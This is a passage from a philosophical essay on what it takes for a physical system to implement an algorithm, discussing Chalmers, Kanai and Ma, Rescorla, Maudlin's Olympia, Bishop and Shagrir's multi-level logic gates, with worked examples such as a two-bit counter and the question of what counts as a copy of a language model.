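Sprevak himself thinks that whether two components are independent depends on what they represent. That might settle the cases of radio signals and delay lines, but we would then need an account of representation before we could say whether a world runs an algorithm.

### States that belong to the system

The copying device seems to lack what Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, call intrinsic realization. Like Chalmers, they define implementation by a mapping that must hold beyond the actual run. A system intrinsically realizes the computation only if the states in the mapping are also the system's own, meaning that each group of physical states makes a difference to how the system behaves and responds to interference, rather than being a group that an observer chose. They propose this as part of a theory of consciousness,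 but the distinction applies to any algorithm.

To find a system's own states, they consider what every admissible reading would show under every admissible intervention and further input. Two physical states count as the same if all these readings would agree. If we may only choose the counter's inputs and watch the lamp, we get the smallest automaton again. If we may also set and read the two cells, the counter has four states, so the high cell counts as part of the machine.

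Kanai and Ma's worked example is a machine with two binary variables, x and y. At each step, x takes the old value of y, and y takes the old value of x XOR the input. The output is x. They compare three devices that produce the same outputs. The first keeps x and y in two registers and overwrites them at every step. The second is an "unfolded" circuit with a fresh pair of nodes for each step. The third is a table of outputs. We can hold y at 0 in the first device for as long as we like by clamping one register. In the second, we would have to clamp a different node at each step, and the table has nothing to clamp. Kanai and Ma conclude that only the first device has the same internal structure as the example.

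This requirement gives the same verdict as the CSA test on the table. The unfolded circuit is harder to judge because, at each step, its nodes depend on one another exactly as x and y should, and only the location of y changes. Virtual memory also changes where values are stored, so a condition loose enough to allow it will probably allow the unfolded circuit too. Whether y has to stay in one place may matter to a theory of consciousness, as Kanai and Ma intend, but not to whether the circuit runs the algorithm.

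In their companion paper, Ma and Kanai require variables that "mutually constrain one another". In the counter, the low cell affects the high cell but not vice versa. Taken strictly, their requirement would exclude the wired counter along with the parity keeper. They mean it as a filter for candidates for consciousness, and it is too strict for a general test of whether a world runs an algorithm.

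It is also doubtful that Kanai and Ma's five conditions for a grouping of physical states to be intrinsic exclude the copying device. Physical processes must support the transitions between groups, and interventions must change the groups in systematic ways. The structure must survive a renaming of the variables. The current group, the intervention and the input must together determine the next group. Finally, each group must be defined by its causal role rather than by an interpretation. The copying device appears to meet the first four conditions, because its mapping gives the right result after any change to its strings. Only the last could exclude it, and that condition restates what we wanted to define.

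If we instead require the finest grouping that the admissible readings can distinguish, we can rule out the wired counter along with the copying device. If we may read the strings in full, each string is a separate state, and the copying device no longer has the counter's four states. The wired counter also has far more than four states if we may read its exact voltages. Kanai and Ma also allow coarser groupings, under which both devices have the four states again.

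So the result depends on which interventions and readings we admit. Ma and Kanai accept that theory guides this choice and that they have no principle for deriving it from the system itself. They reply that the choice is not arbitrary, because a bad one predicts effects that fail to appear when someone intervenes. This is a good answer to Searle's wall and the parity keeper, whose mappings make false predictions when we change one part and leave the rest alone. But the mapping for the copying device makes no false predictions, so no experiment on that device would count against it.

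## Choose the level of detail of the algorithm

So far we have tested for the counter under three descriptions: a function from input sequences to outputs, an automaton with four states, and a combinatorial-state automaton (CSA) with two cells. We can also describe it as a circuit of logic gates, which are components that combine a few bits into one. In this circuit, one XOR gate updates L. An AND gate computes the carry, L AND x, and a wire takes it to a second XOR gate, which updates H.

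| Description | Counter | Parity keeper with tape | Lookup table | Film | Stone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Function | Yes | Yes | Yes, for four steps | No | No |
| Four-state automaton | Yes | Yes | Yes, except at its edge | No | No |
| Two-cell CSA | Yes | No | No | No | No |
| Circuit of three gates | Only if it has these gates | No | No | No | No |

A memory chip that looks up the counter's eight transitions implements the two-cell CSA but not the circuit. Forcing the carry wire to 1 while L and x are both 0 makes the circuit flip H, but the chip has no carry wire. An engineer looking for a faulty wire needs to know about the gates, but for most other purposes the chip is a good counter.

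More detail makes false matches rarer. Every physical system implements an automaton with only one state. The four-state automaton has eight transitions with four possible next states each, so a table filled in at random has a one in 4⁸ = 65,536 chance of matching it. Chalmers makes a similar estimate in *On Implementing a Computation* for a CSA with 1,000 components that can each take ten values. It has 10¹⁰⁰⁰ states, and the chance that arbitrary physical states satisfy all its conditionals is less than one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ raised to the power 10¹⁰⁰⁰.

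### Marr's levels and gradient descent

In 1982 the vision scientist David Marr separated three questions about any system that processes information: what it computes and why, what representations and procedure it uses, and how its physical parts carry out the procedure. The counter reports whether the number of 1s is odd. It does this by keeping a two-bit count with a carry, and it holds the bits as voltages in two cells. Our question is about the procedure, which we can describe in more or less detail.

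*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* illustrates this with stochastic gradient descent, a method for training neural networks by adjusting their weights, the numbers that set the strength of their connections. At each step, the method uses a random sample of data to estimate the gradient, which is how fast the network's error changes as each weight changes. The simplest version multiplies the gradient by a number called the learning rate and subtracts the result from the weights. Another version, Adam, keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient and uses them to rescale the step. With a learning rate of 0.01 and a first gradient of 4, the simplest version moves the weight by 0.04 and Adam moves it by 0.01. If the first gradient were 400, Adam would still move the weight by 0.01.

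A computer that runs Adam with a learning rate of 0.01 also runs Adam and, in the broad sense, stochastic gradient descent. A computer that uses a learning rate of 0.001 runs Adam too, but not Adam with a rate of 0.01. To test for Adam without specifying the rate, we ask whether there is some rate at which all the conditionals hold. We must require one rate for the whole network, or at least a rule that sets it. If we could choose a new rate for every weight at every step, a device could change its weights by any amounts in the right directions and still pass.

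### What counts as a copy of an AI system

A language model is a neural network that takes a text and gives a probability for each possible next word or part of a word. We could describe its algorithm as the function it computes, the procedure it has learned for some task, its weights at a given numerical precision, or the compiled instructions that the chip carries out.

The level of detail we choose affects what counts as a copy. Engineers often round a model's weights to save memory, and they move models from one kind of chip to another. They could retrain a model on the same data from different random starting weights. We can also imagine a lookup table that stores the model's output for every text up to some length.

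| Description | Rounded weights | Another chip | Retrained model | Lookup table |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact function | Only if no output changes | Only if it rounds sums the same way | Almost certainly not | Yes |
| Learned procedure | If the procedure survives the rounding | Yes | If training led to the same procedure | No |
| Weights at a given precision | No | Yes, apart from small differences in sums | No | No |
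| Compiled code | Usually not, as the arithmetic differs | Only with the same instruction set | Yes, if the weights count as data | No |

These descriptions can't be ranked from lenient to strict. If we require the exact function, the lookup table counts as running the algorithm but the rounded version doesn't, even though most people would call the rounded version the same model.

Rounding a network's weights can change the function it computes. Suppose a tiny network outputs 1 if 0.52a + 0.47b is more than 0.5, and 0 otherwise, where a and b are each 0 or 1. Its output always equals a. If we round both weights to 0.5, the output is 1 only when a and b are both 1, so the network computes AND instead of copying a. In a large language model, rounding mostly matters when two possible next words are almost equally likely, which does happen.

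Moving a model to another chip can have the same effect. If a chip keeps three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 comes to 1000, because the chip rounds 1004 to 1000 after each addition, but 1000 + (4 + 4) comes to 1010, because it rounds 1008 up. Chips that add many numbers in parallel may add them in different orders, so the same weights can give slightly different probabilities. We could require only nearly the same outputs, but the lookup table would still pass.

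Under the CSA definition, the rounded model isn't a copy either. Suppose one device adds numbers with one decimal place and another adds only whole numbers. We map each number in the first device to the nearest whole number. The first device adds 0.4 and 0.4 to get 0.8, which rounds to 1, while the second adds 0 and 0 to get 0. Always rounding down fails too, for example with 0.5 + 0.5. So the more precise device does not implement the less precise one. Nor does the less precise device implement the more precise one, because it has too few states.

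Defining the algorithm by an exact list of weights excludes even more obvious copies. If we reorder the neurons in a layer and rearrange their connections to match, the network works as before, but the list of weights is different. The CSA definition handles this case because its mapping can pair regions with components in any order.

The learned procedure is the most useful description for comparing retrained models. If a network has learned to add numbers by carrying digits, a retrained network with different weights may also carry digits, or it may have memorised many sums. We have to look inside the retrained network to find out which. But two models could both carry digits and have little else in common.

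Compiled code is a very detailed description, but it usually loads the weights from memory, so the same code can run any model of the same design. Chalmers suggests treating a programmable computer as a CSA with parameters, where each setting makes it implement a different CSA. We describe one model if we hold the weights fixed as parameters, but a machine that can run many models if we treat them as part of the state.

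Compiled code also ties the algorithm to an instruction set, the list of basic operations that a kind of chip supports. Curtis-Trudel points out that an instruction set can explain why one chip needs fewer operations than another, without hardware details. A description can also specify the hardware. *Implementation as Resemblance* (2020) includes the example of requiring silicon, four cores and a speed of 2.4 GHz, which would exclude the same program on a slower chip.

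### Is there a general rule for sameness?

*Towards a Definition of an Algorithm* treats an algorithm as a class of programs that are essentially the same, much as a fraction is a class of pairs of integers, so that 1/2 and 2/4 are the same number. At one extreme, every program is its own algorithm, and at the other, all programs that compute the same function are one algorithm. We want something in between, because mergesort and quicksort both sort lists but do it differently. *Theoretical Computer Science for the Working Category Theorist* (2017) uses this example and describes "essentially the same" as partly subjective.

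*When are two algorithms the same?* (2008) argues that there is no suitable way to sort programs into classes that each correspond to one algorithm. Rounding suggests one reason to agree. Dropping the sixteenth decimal place of every weight seems to leave the algorithm unchanged, and so does then dropping the fifteenth. If every such step preserves the algorithm, then a version whose weights are all whole numbers runs the same algorithm as the original. To avoid this conclusion, we would have to pick a decimal place whose removal changes the algorithm.

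A paper with the same main title, *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), instead proposes a distance between programs based on chains of rewrites that leave the function unchanged. This distance does not apply to rounding, which can change the function, but a similar measure could let small differences add up.

*Implementation as Resemblance* makes implementation a matter of degree. We count the features in the description that the system has, then subtract the number it lacks and the number of extra features it has. Suppose the features are the counter's eight transitions and a faulty counter stays at 3 instead of returning to 0. It has seven of the right transitions, lacks one and has one extra, so it scores 7 − 1 − 1 = 5, compared with 8 for a perfect counter. The proposal leaves open what score is high enough. The score also depends on which features we list, so we must choose a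 level of detail before calculating it.

On a strict view, a system that nearly matches an algorithm implements a slightly different one that includes the errors. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* accepts this, but suggests that the simpler algorithm might still explain more. It may predict the system's behaviour better in new cases, or a larger system may treat the deviations as errors and correct them. These are good reasons to call a rounded model a copy, but they depend on what we want to explain.

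### Programs that run on other programs

Suppose the counter runs on a virtual machine, which is a program that behaves like a computer, and the virtual machine runs on a laptop. One mapping takes states of the laptop's circuits to states of the virtual machine, and another takes states of the virtual machine to states of the counter. If the strong conditionals hold for both mappings, they also hold when one mapping is applied after the other, so the laptop implements the counter.

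The result of the test depends on what we count as a step. On an input of 1, the program might copy L to a spare variable, flip L, and then flip H if the spare variable holds 1. On its way from 01 to 10, it passes through 00, because it flips L before H. The counter's table has no transition from 01 to 00, so the program passes the test only if we read the cells after each complete update. We should decide in advance when to read them, for example whenever the program is waiting for its next input. Otherwise, we could choose whichever moments gave the sequence we wanted.

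Chalmers translates other kinds of computation into CSAs, so that one definition covers them all. The CSA for a Turing machine has one component for the internal state of the head, which reads and writes the tape, and one for each square of the tape. A square's component records its symbol and whether the head is there. Suppose the head writes a 1 and moves right. We can treat this as one transition, or as two with a state in between. Chalmers says such choices matter little. But a machine that writes and moves at the same time never enters the state in between, so strictly it implements only the version with one transition.

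Programs in languages such as Pascal leave more of these decisions open. Rescorla objects in *A Theory of Computational Implementation* that Chalmers does not explain what makes a particular CSA the right translation of a program. Miłkowski (2011) similarly thinks that Chalmers gives too little attention to what is actually implemented.

### Who chooses the description?

Chalmers answers that many descriptions are objectively true of the same system, so we need only say which one we are asking about. Rescorla doubts that a description of causal structure is always enough, and does not define implementation in simpler terms. On Rescorla's account, a system implements a model if the model describes it accurately, which means that the system can be in the states the model specifies and would reliably move between them in the way it specifies. How scientists and engineers use the model determines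 which states those are.

In Rescorla's example, an architect orders an elevator that implements a simple automaton with four buttons and four states, each combining an open or closed door with the first or second floor. The engineer delivers a box that never moves. It has the right buttons, a working door and a red light that is on when the elevator should be on the first floor and off when it should be on the second. The box's transitions match the architect's transition table exactly, but Rescorla argues that the box does not implement the architect's automaton, because that automaton's states include being on the second floor. The box and a real elevator both implement an automaton with the same table and unlabelled states.

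Rescorla makes the same argument about numbers. Euclid's algorithm finds the greatest common divisor of two numbers by repeatedly dividing and taking the remainder. Suppose two physically identical machines receive "115" and "20" and produce "15". In a society that writes numbers in base 10, this is the correct remainder. In a society that uses base 13, the same numerals stand for 187, 26 and 18, so the output is wrong because the correct remainder is 5. Rescorla concludes that only the machine in the base-10 society runs Euclid's algorithm. Both machines carry out the same procedure on numerals, however, so we have to say whether we are looking for a procedure on numbers or on numerals.

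For Curtis-Trudel, the choice of labelling scheme, which groups physical states and gives each group a label, depends on context. Engineers who run a virtual machine, for example, have a reason to adopt a new scheme for the same hardware. A scheme for digital computers may group states by voltage, and one for brains may group them partly by chemistry. Curtis-Trudel accepts the awkward consequence that brains would not compute under the first scheme and computers would not compute under the second. Scientists can avoid confusion by saying which scheme they are using. But someone searching a world for copies of an algorithm needs a scheme that covers every material, or they will overlook a person who runs the algorithm on slips of paper.

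The three accounts agree about many cases once we write the description out in full. All of them can accept that the box implements the automaton with unlabelled states, although Curtis-Trudel would add that this is relative to a scheme in which the light stands for one of the automaton's features. They differ mainly over short descriptions, such as "Euclid's algorithm", and over what fills in the missing details. A candidate world may contain no engineers or scientists whose practice could fill them in, so whoever asks the question has to supply them.

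### Does a reasoner's source code settle it?

A reasoner that knows its own source code has a detailed description of its algorithm, but the code does not specify which details a copy must share.

Suppose the reasoner is the counter, and its source code contains the variables H and L and their update rules. Many compilers, which translate source code into instructions for a chip, remove calculations that cannot affect the output. Here the compiler may delete H, and the result is the parity keeper without its tape. If the reasoner then searches its world for a two-cell CSA, it will not find the device running its own code. If it searches for anything that computes the same function, it will find that device but also lookup tables.

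Requiring exactly the same text would be too strict, because renaming a variable would then create a new algorithm. The text also doesn't specify whether each variable must stay in one physical place. Rescorla thinks our use of most computational models leaves this open, and suggests that a designer can stipulate the answer.

For a neural network, it is not clear which text is the source code. A short program may run the network, but it could run many other networks, and most of what distinguishes this one is in its weights. The training program and its data are another candidate, but training again may produce a different network.

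So the reasoner also has to decide which changes to its code would leave it the same reasoner. New variable names or a new chip would pose little difficulty for the counter, but deleting H is a harder case. If the counter would be the same reasoner without H, then so is everything that keeps track of parity. If it would not, then the compiled program, which lacks H, is not running the counter's algorithm, even though the compiler worked correctly.

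## Choose which alternatives count and what is held fixed

After describing the counter as two cells with eight transitions, we still have to say in which situations those transitions must hold. Chalmers requires them to hold in all situations, or perhaps most. We could test every combination of cell states and input, only the states the counter can reach from its start, only the inputs its surroundings could deliver, or only the actual run. A device can pass on one of these ranges and fail on another.

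| Situations tested | Counter's transitions covered | Parity keeper as a two-cell counter | Film as a two-cell counter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every combination of cells and input | 8 | Fails | Fails |
| Every state reachable from 00 in four steps | 8 | Passes | Fails |
| Only the second input can vary | 5 | Passes | Fails |
| The actual run | 4 | Passes | Passes |

A test limited to reachable states can cover the counter's whole table and still not exclude the parity keeper. A counter that starts in 00 can use all eight transitions within four steps, including the one from 11 back to 00, which it reaches if the feeder delivers four 1s. But the parity keeper failed the two-cell test only when its tape and its working cell differed in parity, and no run from the normal start produces that difference. If we want to exclude the parity keeper, we have to include combinations that would arise only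 if someone interfered with it.

The surroundings may be able to deliver an even smaller range of inputs. Suppose the feeder has a switch that sets its second symbol, and nothing else about it can change. It can deliver 1, 0, 1, 1 or 1, 1, 1, 1, and these two sequences use five of the counter's transitions. A device that broke down whenever it received a 0 in state 00, 10 or 11 would pass a test limited to these sequences.

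Now suppose we hold the feeder completely fixed, as an engineer might to study the counter in its normal surroundings. The law is deterministic and the feeder's symbols are part of the world's starting state, so if the counter must also start in 00, only one history is possible, and it uses four transitions. The film then passes the test again, and so does the stone if we ask only for a four-state automaton. Holding the surroundings fixed is enough to bring back Putnam's problem.

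We can avoid it without touching the feeder by varying the counter's own state. The feeder delivers a 1 at the first step and a 0 at the second, so putting the counter into each of its four states before each step checks all eight transitions. The film fails this test. If the projector starts on the second frame, which shows 01, it moves to the third frame, which also shows 01, but a counter in state 01 that receives a 1 goes to 10.

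This works only because the feeder delivers both symbols. If it delivered only 1s, the counter would go through a single cycle, which a clock can also do. So a test should vary the state and the input independently.

### Power, heat and stray particles

No computer passes the test in every situation, since in some it is about to fall into a furnace, and Chalmers leaves open whether to exclude such cases. If we exclude nothing, no physical system implements anything interesting. If we may exclude whatever we like, we can exclude every situation with a cloud, and then the stone reliably warms from s₀ to s₄. This makes the stone a clock, which can implement automata without inputs but still not the counter. A permissive choice of background conditions therefore weakens the test most when we leave out the inputs.

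*Computation and Consciousness* (Maudlin 1989) describes a more ordinary practice, in which we identify a machine's internal states and its parameters of normal operation, then work out by physical analysis how the states are connected. For the counter, these parameters might be a five-volt supply and a temperature between 0 and 70 degrees.

We should state the parameters in physical terms before the test, because a condition like "whenever the counter works properly" would excuse every failure. The parameters should also be the same for every state and input. If a counter overheats only when it goes from 11 to 00, we can't exclude that transition by blaming bad cooling, because the failure depends on the count.

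The background we hold fixed can include outside intervention. Maudlin imagines a computer that completes one cycle every thousand years and spends the other 999 years with its parts scattered. Its computational description is unchanged as long as someone always reassembles it. We have to hold the reassembly fixed, and we may do so because it happens the same way whatever state the machine is in.

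Rare faults need a different treatment, since a stray particle might flip one of the counter's cells at any time, in any state. We could require each transition to hold in nearly all of the situations that stand for it, but that requires a way of weighing situations. We can count rows in a world of hats, but a world with continuous quantities has infinitely many states, and its law may not give us a natural measure over them. Small chances of error also add up over many steps. If the counter goes wrong once in a billion steps on average, it will almost certainly get through four steps, but the chance of at least one error in a billion steps is about 63 per cent.

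### How long the machine has to last

The lookup table seems to fail as a counter because it has no entry for a fifth step. But no machine or person lasts forever, and the counter's own cells will eventually corrode, so nothing would pass a test that required counting without end.

When the cells corrode, the parameters of normal operation no longer hold. Until then, all eight transitions apply at every step, and the counter can be in any of its four states at the thousandth step just as at the fourth. The lookup table, by contrast, runs out under normal conditions, so some of its transitions are missing. Its builder would have to add 32 entries to get through one more step.

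We can therefore reject the table without requiring a machine to last forever, if we treat wear as a failure of the background and a missing entry as a failure of the machine. If we instead require only four steps, the table implements the four-state automaton for those steps. The circuit that Kanai and Ma unfold, with new nodes for each step, has the same kind of limit because it stops after a fixed number of steps, T.

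Some horizons are legitimate, though. A laptop has limited memory, so it can sort lists only up to a certain length. It is sensible to say that the laptop runs a sorting algorithm on lists that fit, and to put that bound into the description before testing. Mathematicians describe sorting algorithms without any such limit, so a strict test without the bound would imply that no laptop has ever run one.

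### Jamming the transitions that the run did not use

Suppose we build the counter from clockwork, with a separate lever for each of its eight transitions, and hang a metal wedge beside each of the four levers that the run does not move. The wedges touch nothing during the run, but if one of those levers did move, it would hit its wedge and leave the cells stuck halfway between 0 and 1.

During the run, the same levers move in the jammed counter as in the intact one, and the cells and the lamp show the same values. Yet if we test the whole table, only the intact device is a counter modulo 4, and the difference is due to four pieces of metal that did nothing during the run.

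We can't exclude the wedges as extraordinary surroundings, as we could a hammer, because they interfere only with particular states and inputs. If we excluded the wedges, we would have to exclude every other defect too.

The jammed counter correctly handles three of the sixteen possible sequences of four inputs: 1011, 1001 and 1000. It is plainly a bad counter, but it is harder to say whether it counted correctly on the one occasion when it ran or only appeared to.

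### Maudlin's Olympia

Maudlin uses a much larger version of this case against the view that running the right program is enough for consciousness. The view has two parts. First, for some program and some tape, any machine that runs the program on that tape has a certain experience, such as a toothache. Second, nothing has the toothache unless it is performing some nontrivial computation. Maudlin adds the supervenience thesis, on which two systems that go through exactly the same physical activity over a period have the same experiences during it.

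Maudlin starts with any Turing machine that runs the program and calls it Klara. Its tape is a row of water troughs, each storing one bit by being full or empty. We record the order in which Klara visits the troughs when it runs the program on the chosen tape, then rearrange the troughs in that order. If Klara visits a trough twice, we add a second trough and connect the two with a pipe so that they fill and drain together. With a map of the new positions, Klara works as before.

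Now that Klara only moves along the row, we can replace it with a simple arm. The arm travels from left to right with a hose, filling the troughs Klara would have filled and knocking open the drains of those Klara would have emptied. It makes all the right changes in the right order, and we could let each of its positions stand for one of Klara's states. But it would do the same things whatever the troughs contained. Maudlin concludes that the arm processes no information, and that someone who explains consciousness by computation can't say the arm has a toothache.

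The arm alone does not respond correctly to other tapes, so Maudlin adds machinery that does, and that stays still on the expected tape. Each trough gets a float, and a latch holds the float at the level where the water should be. The arm releases the latch as it passes. Beside each trough stands a complete copy of Klara, set to the state Klara would be in at that step and held there by a block of wood between its gears. A chain connects the float to the block. If the water is at the expected level, the float doesn't move. Otherwise the float rises or falls and pulls out the block, the copy of Klara takes over the computation, and another chain stops the arm.

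Maudlin calls the whole machine Olympia. We say Olympia is in a given state if a running copy of Klara is in that state or the arm is passing over the trough that corresponds to that state. Under this definition, every transition in the program's table holds for any tape, so Olympia runs the program.

On the original tape, however, only the arm and the latches move, so disconnecting the copies of Klara doesn't change the physical activity. A computational theory of consciousness implies that the machine has a toothache when the copies are connected, because it runs the program, but not when they are disconnected, because it then computes nothing of interest. Under the supervenience thesis, machines with the same physical activity must either both have a toothache or both lack one. Maudlin keeps the thesis and concludes that no computational theory of consciousness is possible.

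Maudlin also gives two gentler versions, to answer the objection that removing so much machinery must change the physical activity. In one, we hang a thin piece of metal between the gears of each copy. The metal doesn't touch the gears, but it would jam them if the wood came out. In the other, the chains rust a little more with each run, until they would snap if anything pulled them. At that moment the toothache would have to stop, although nothing in the run has changed.

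Maudlin's pinball example suggests that two systems are not engaged in different activity just because their counterfactuals differ. In it, someone removes a few pins that the ball never goes near. This changes what the ball would do after a different push, but not what it does on its actual path, and a physicist would explain that path in the same way as before.

The contradiction concerns experience, and it disappears if we ask only what Olympia implements. Maudlin accepts that the machine runs the program when the chains are sound and does not run it when they are too weak. A property can depend on parts that have never been used, as a bridge's strength depends partly on girders that no traffic has yet tested. The supervenience thesis makes this dependence look absurd, but the thesis rests on reasons specific to experience, for example that a toothache happens at a definite time and is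 complete while it lasts.

Klein (2019), in *Computation, consciousness, and "Computation and consciousness"*, also points out that Maudlin does not need Putnam's claim that every sufficiently complex object implements every finite automaton. Maudlin presupposes that suitable requirements on counterfactuals prevent this. So we can't use Olympia to show that these requirements are mistaken about implementation, because Maudlin's argument depends on them.

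One of Maudlin's remarks does apply here. Intelligence seems to be a capacity, and capacities can depend on idle parts. But we exercise capacities on particular occasions, so moving the pieces of metal a few centimetres would change Olympia from solving a problem intelligently to solving it stupidly, even though its movements stay the same. The jammed counter raises a similar problem. Being a counter is a capacity that the jammed device lacks, but having counted to 3 seems to be something that happened.

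### Bishop's two robots

Bishop (2002), in *Counterfactuals cannot count*, argues for a similar conclusion by removing a machine's transitions one at a time. He starts with Turing's example of a three-position wheel that moves to the next position every second unless a brake is on. The wheel's state table branches because the next position depends on the brake. If we fix the brake as on or off for the whole period, the branches disappear. The wheel then either goes round or stays where it is, and any object that passes through a series of different states, such as a car's milometer, can match the sequence by Putnam's method. Bishop's claim is weaker than Putnam's, since he claims only that every open system goes through the automaton's states for one particular input over a finite time.

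Suppose that a robot has experiences because of the program it runs, and that it spends some minutes looking at a red square and reporting the colour. Its input is fixed. We delete a transition that the program could have taken but doesn't, and repeat this until we have a second robot whose program is a single line of states with no branches. All the robots in between behave in the same way.

If the first robot has a bright experience of red and the last has none, the experience must change somewhere along the series. But each robot differs from its neighbour only in a transition that neither of them uses. Bishop finds it implausible that deleting an unused transition could alter an experience, and infers that the first and last robots have the same one. Since any open system could supply the last robot's sequence of states, every open system would then have experiences if anything did. Bishop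 concludes that functionalism is false.

Bishop also reports Chalmers's reply that the first robot is sensitive to its input, while the last one runs like a clockwork toy. Bishop responds by imagining damage to the link between the first robot's camera and its memory, so that the memory always holds a picture of a red square. The damaged robot is no longer sensitive to what is in front of it, but its program and data are the same as before, so its experience should be too.

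Breaking the camera's link and deleting transitions are different operations. With the link broken, the program still has all its transitions, and it would report a blue square if someone put one into its memory. Deleting the transitions removes that response. Similarly, if we glued the feeder so that it always delivered 1, 0, 1, 1, the counter would still have its eight transitions, whereas the wedges reduce them to four.

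A gradual series of deletions isn't puzzling for implementation. Each wedge makes one more conditional false, and the device stops implementing the whole table at the first wedge, so implementation doesn't have to fade gradually. We may still doubt that such a small change should matter, but the definition gives an exact answer at every step.

Bishop's final step, from the last robot to any open system, is also weaker than the steps before it. When the jammed counter is in state 01 and receives a 1, it goes to 10 because its low cell held a 1, and it would do so on any occasion. A stone's states, labelled after the event, have no such connection. Even if the jammed counter did count to 3, it doesn't follow that the film or the stone did.

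### What the parts did during the run

Several replies to Maudlin give idle machinery a smaller role while still excluding the film. Barnes (1991), in *The Causal History of Computational Activity*, argues that a system computes only if the input it computes on is an active cause of its activity. Olympia fails this condition because the arm moves the same way whatever the water does. The film also fails it, because the feeder does not affect the projector.

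The jammed counter meets Barnes's condition. Each symbol moves a lever, and each lever sets the cells. If any one of the four symbols had been different, the next state would have been different, although at the first and fourth steps it would have been a broken state. Barnes offers the condition only as a necessary one, though, and the parity keeper also meets it. It excludes replays but doesn't determine which of the remaining devices are counters.

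Klein (2008), in *Dispositional implementation solves the superfluous structure problem*, goes further by changing what it takes to implement a program. On Klein's dispositional account, computational activity depends entirely on changes in the intrinsic properties of the material that does the computing. Structure that isn't involved in those changes is not needed, so a system can implement a program running on some possible inputs but not on others. On this account, the jammed counter runs the counter's program on 1, 0, 1, 1 and on the two other sequences that keep clear of the wedges. The wedges affect only what it can do with other sequences.

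This is close to what we would say of a piano with a broken key when someone plays a tune that doesn't need that key. Hardcastle makes a related point in *Conscious Computations*, arguing that Maudlin confuses an algorithm for computing a function, which covers every input, with the actual computations a device performs on the inputs it gets.

But as we saw earlier, 256 programs contain these four transitions. If the jammed counter is running the program that counts modulo 4, it seems to be running the other 255 equally. That may be harmless, since the device performs one short computation that all these programs share. To know whether a world contains one of those programs and not the others, however, we need more than the transitions the run used.

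In a June 2026 paper, Kanai and Ma propose a stricter link between activity and counterfactuals. The parts of a system that would produce its unused transitions must be "load-bearing" in the actual run, meaning that they help produce the states that occur. Their example is the machine with two registers, x and y. The run reads and writes the y register at every step, and the same register would carry the effects if someone changed y, so the counterfactuals depend on a part that the run already uses.

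Kanai and Ma describe the arm as the idle part when they apply this condition to Olympia, but in Maudlin's construction the arm carries out the whole run and the copies of Klara are idle. The condition still excludes Olympia, because the unused transitions would be produced by the copies, which play no part in the run.

Under this proposal, removing the wedges from the jammed counter makes no difference, because the four unused levers still play no part in the run and the transitions they would produce don't count. This fits the intuition that untouched wedges can't matter, but it has the odd result that even a working counter doesn't implement the counter's table during this run. If the feeder had delivered a different sequence, a different part of the table would have counted. The memory chip that stores the eight transitions doesn't implement the table either, because it reads only four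 entries.

The counter made of three logic gates does pass. Its gates work at every step, and the same gate that flips the low cell when a 1 arrives would have left it alone if a 0 had arrived. We couldn't jam only the four unused transitions without adding something that detected them. But some transistors inside a gate may stay idle for some inputs, so whether the counter passes also depends on the level of description.

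A theory of consciousness may reasonably let a machine's status depend on which of its parts are active. This is a poor rule for algorithms, because a word processor still contains a spelling checker when nobody is using it.

The replies therefore suit different questions. To find out whether a world contains a counter, or what a device would do with its next input, we should test the whole table, and the jammed counter fails. To find out whether a particular calculation took place, we can check which transitions the device used and whether its own states and inputs produced them. The jammed counter passes this second test, and we can reject the film under either one.

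### Counting the automata that remain

The clock and dial example shows that requirements on counterfactuals don't exclude every trivial implementation, and many philosophers think these requirements are too weak to answer Putnam. One defence is to compare the number of automata a device implements with the number it could implement if we were free to rewire it.

If we look only at the actual run, the stone fits all 65,536 possible tables for four states and two inputs. The jammed counter's four states can be labelled in 24 ways. If a table has to match only the counter's four working transitions, each labelling fits 256 tables, so the counter fits at most 24 × 256 = 6,144.

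When tested on all its transitions, the intact counter fits six cyclic arrangements of the four labels. An input of 0 always leaves its state unchanged, an input of 1 always moves it to the next state in a cycle, and four labels can be arranged in a cycle in only six ways.

The share shrinks quickly for larger devices. A device with ten states and two inputs has at most 10! = 3,628,800 labellings, but there are 10²⁰ possible transition tables for automata of that size, so the device implements fewer than one in 10¹³ of those automata.

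Most of those 3,628,800 tables differ only in the names of their states, and we already know that a single computer can run many programs at once. The number will still be too large for someone who thinks that a device must run only one computation, or very few.

A more serious limit is that the count compares a device with automata of its own size. A device with many more states than the automaton has many more labellings, possibly enough to cover every small table. The clock's match depends on this, and so does that of the parity keeper, whose tape can show 31 different readings by the fourth step. We should be more suspicious of a match when the device passes through many states to imitate an algorithm that needs only four.

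## Draw the line between the system and its surroundings

A device can pass every test described so far for two different algorithms at once, using the same voltages for both. Shagrir describes a gate with two input wires and one output wire. The voltage on each wire is low (0 to 3 volts), middle (4 to 6) or high (7 to 10). The output is low if both inputs are low, high if both are high, and middle otherwise. To read this as a logic gate, we have to say which voltages count as 1.

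| Inputs | Output | Only high counts as 1 | Middle and high count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| low, low | low | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 0 → 0 |
| low, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| low, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 0, 1 → 1 |
| middle, low | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
| middle, middle | middle | 0, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| middle, high | middle | 0, 1 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, low | middle | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 0 → 1 |
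| high, middle | middle | 1, 0 → 0 | 1, 1 → 1 |
| high, high | high | 1, 1 → 1 | 1, 1 → 1 |

The three-level gate computes AND if only high voltage counts as 1, and OR if middle voltage counts too. Its causal structure is the same under both readings. Neither reading relies on Putnam's trick, because each one groups neighbouring voltages, uses the same threshold for every wire and holds for all nine pairs of inputs, including pairs the gate never receives.

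Swapping the names 0 and 1 turns AND into OR without changing which voltages are grouped together, but two readings of a gate can also group the voltages differently. Shagrir draws this distinction in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*. Another of Shagrir's gates outputs high if exactly one input is high, low if both are low, and middle otherwise. It computes XOR if only high counts as 1, and OR if middle counts too. Swapping names can't turn XOR into OR, so these two readings differ in how they group the voltages.

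We can build the counter from two XOR gates and one AND gate. Suppose an input of 0 arrives as 2 volts and an input of 1 as 8 volts, and both cells start at 2 volts.

| Step | Input | Voltages in H and L | Only 8 volts counts as 1 | 5 and 8 volts count as 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | none | 2, 2 | 00 | 00 |
| 1 | 1 | 5, 8 | 01 | 11 |
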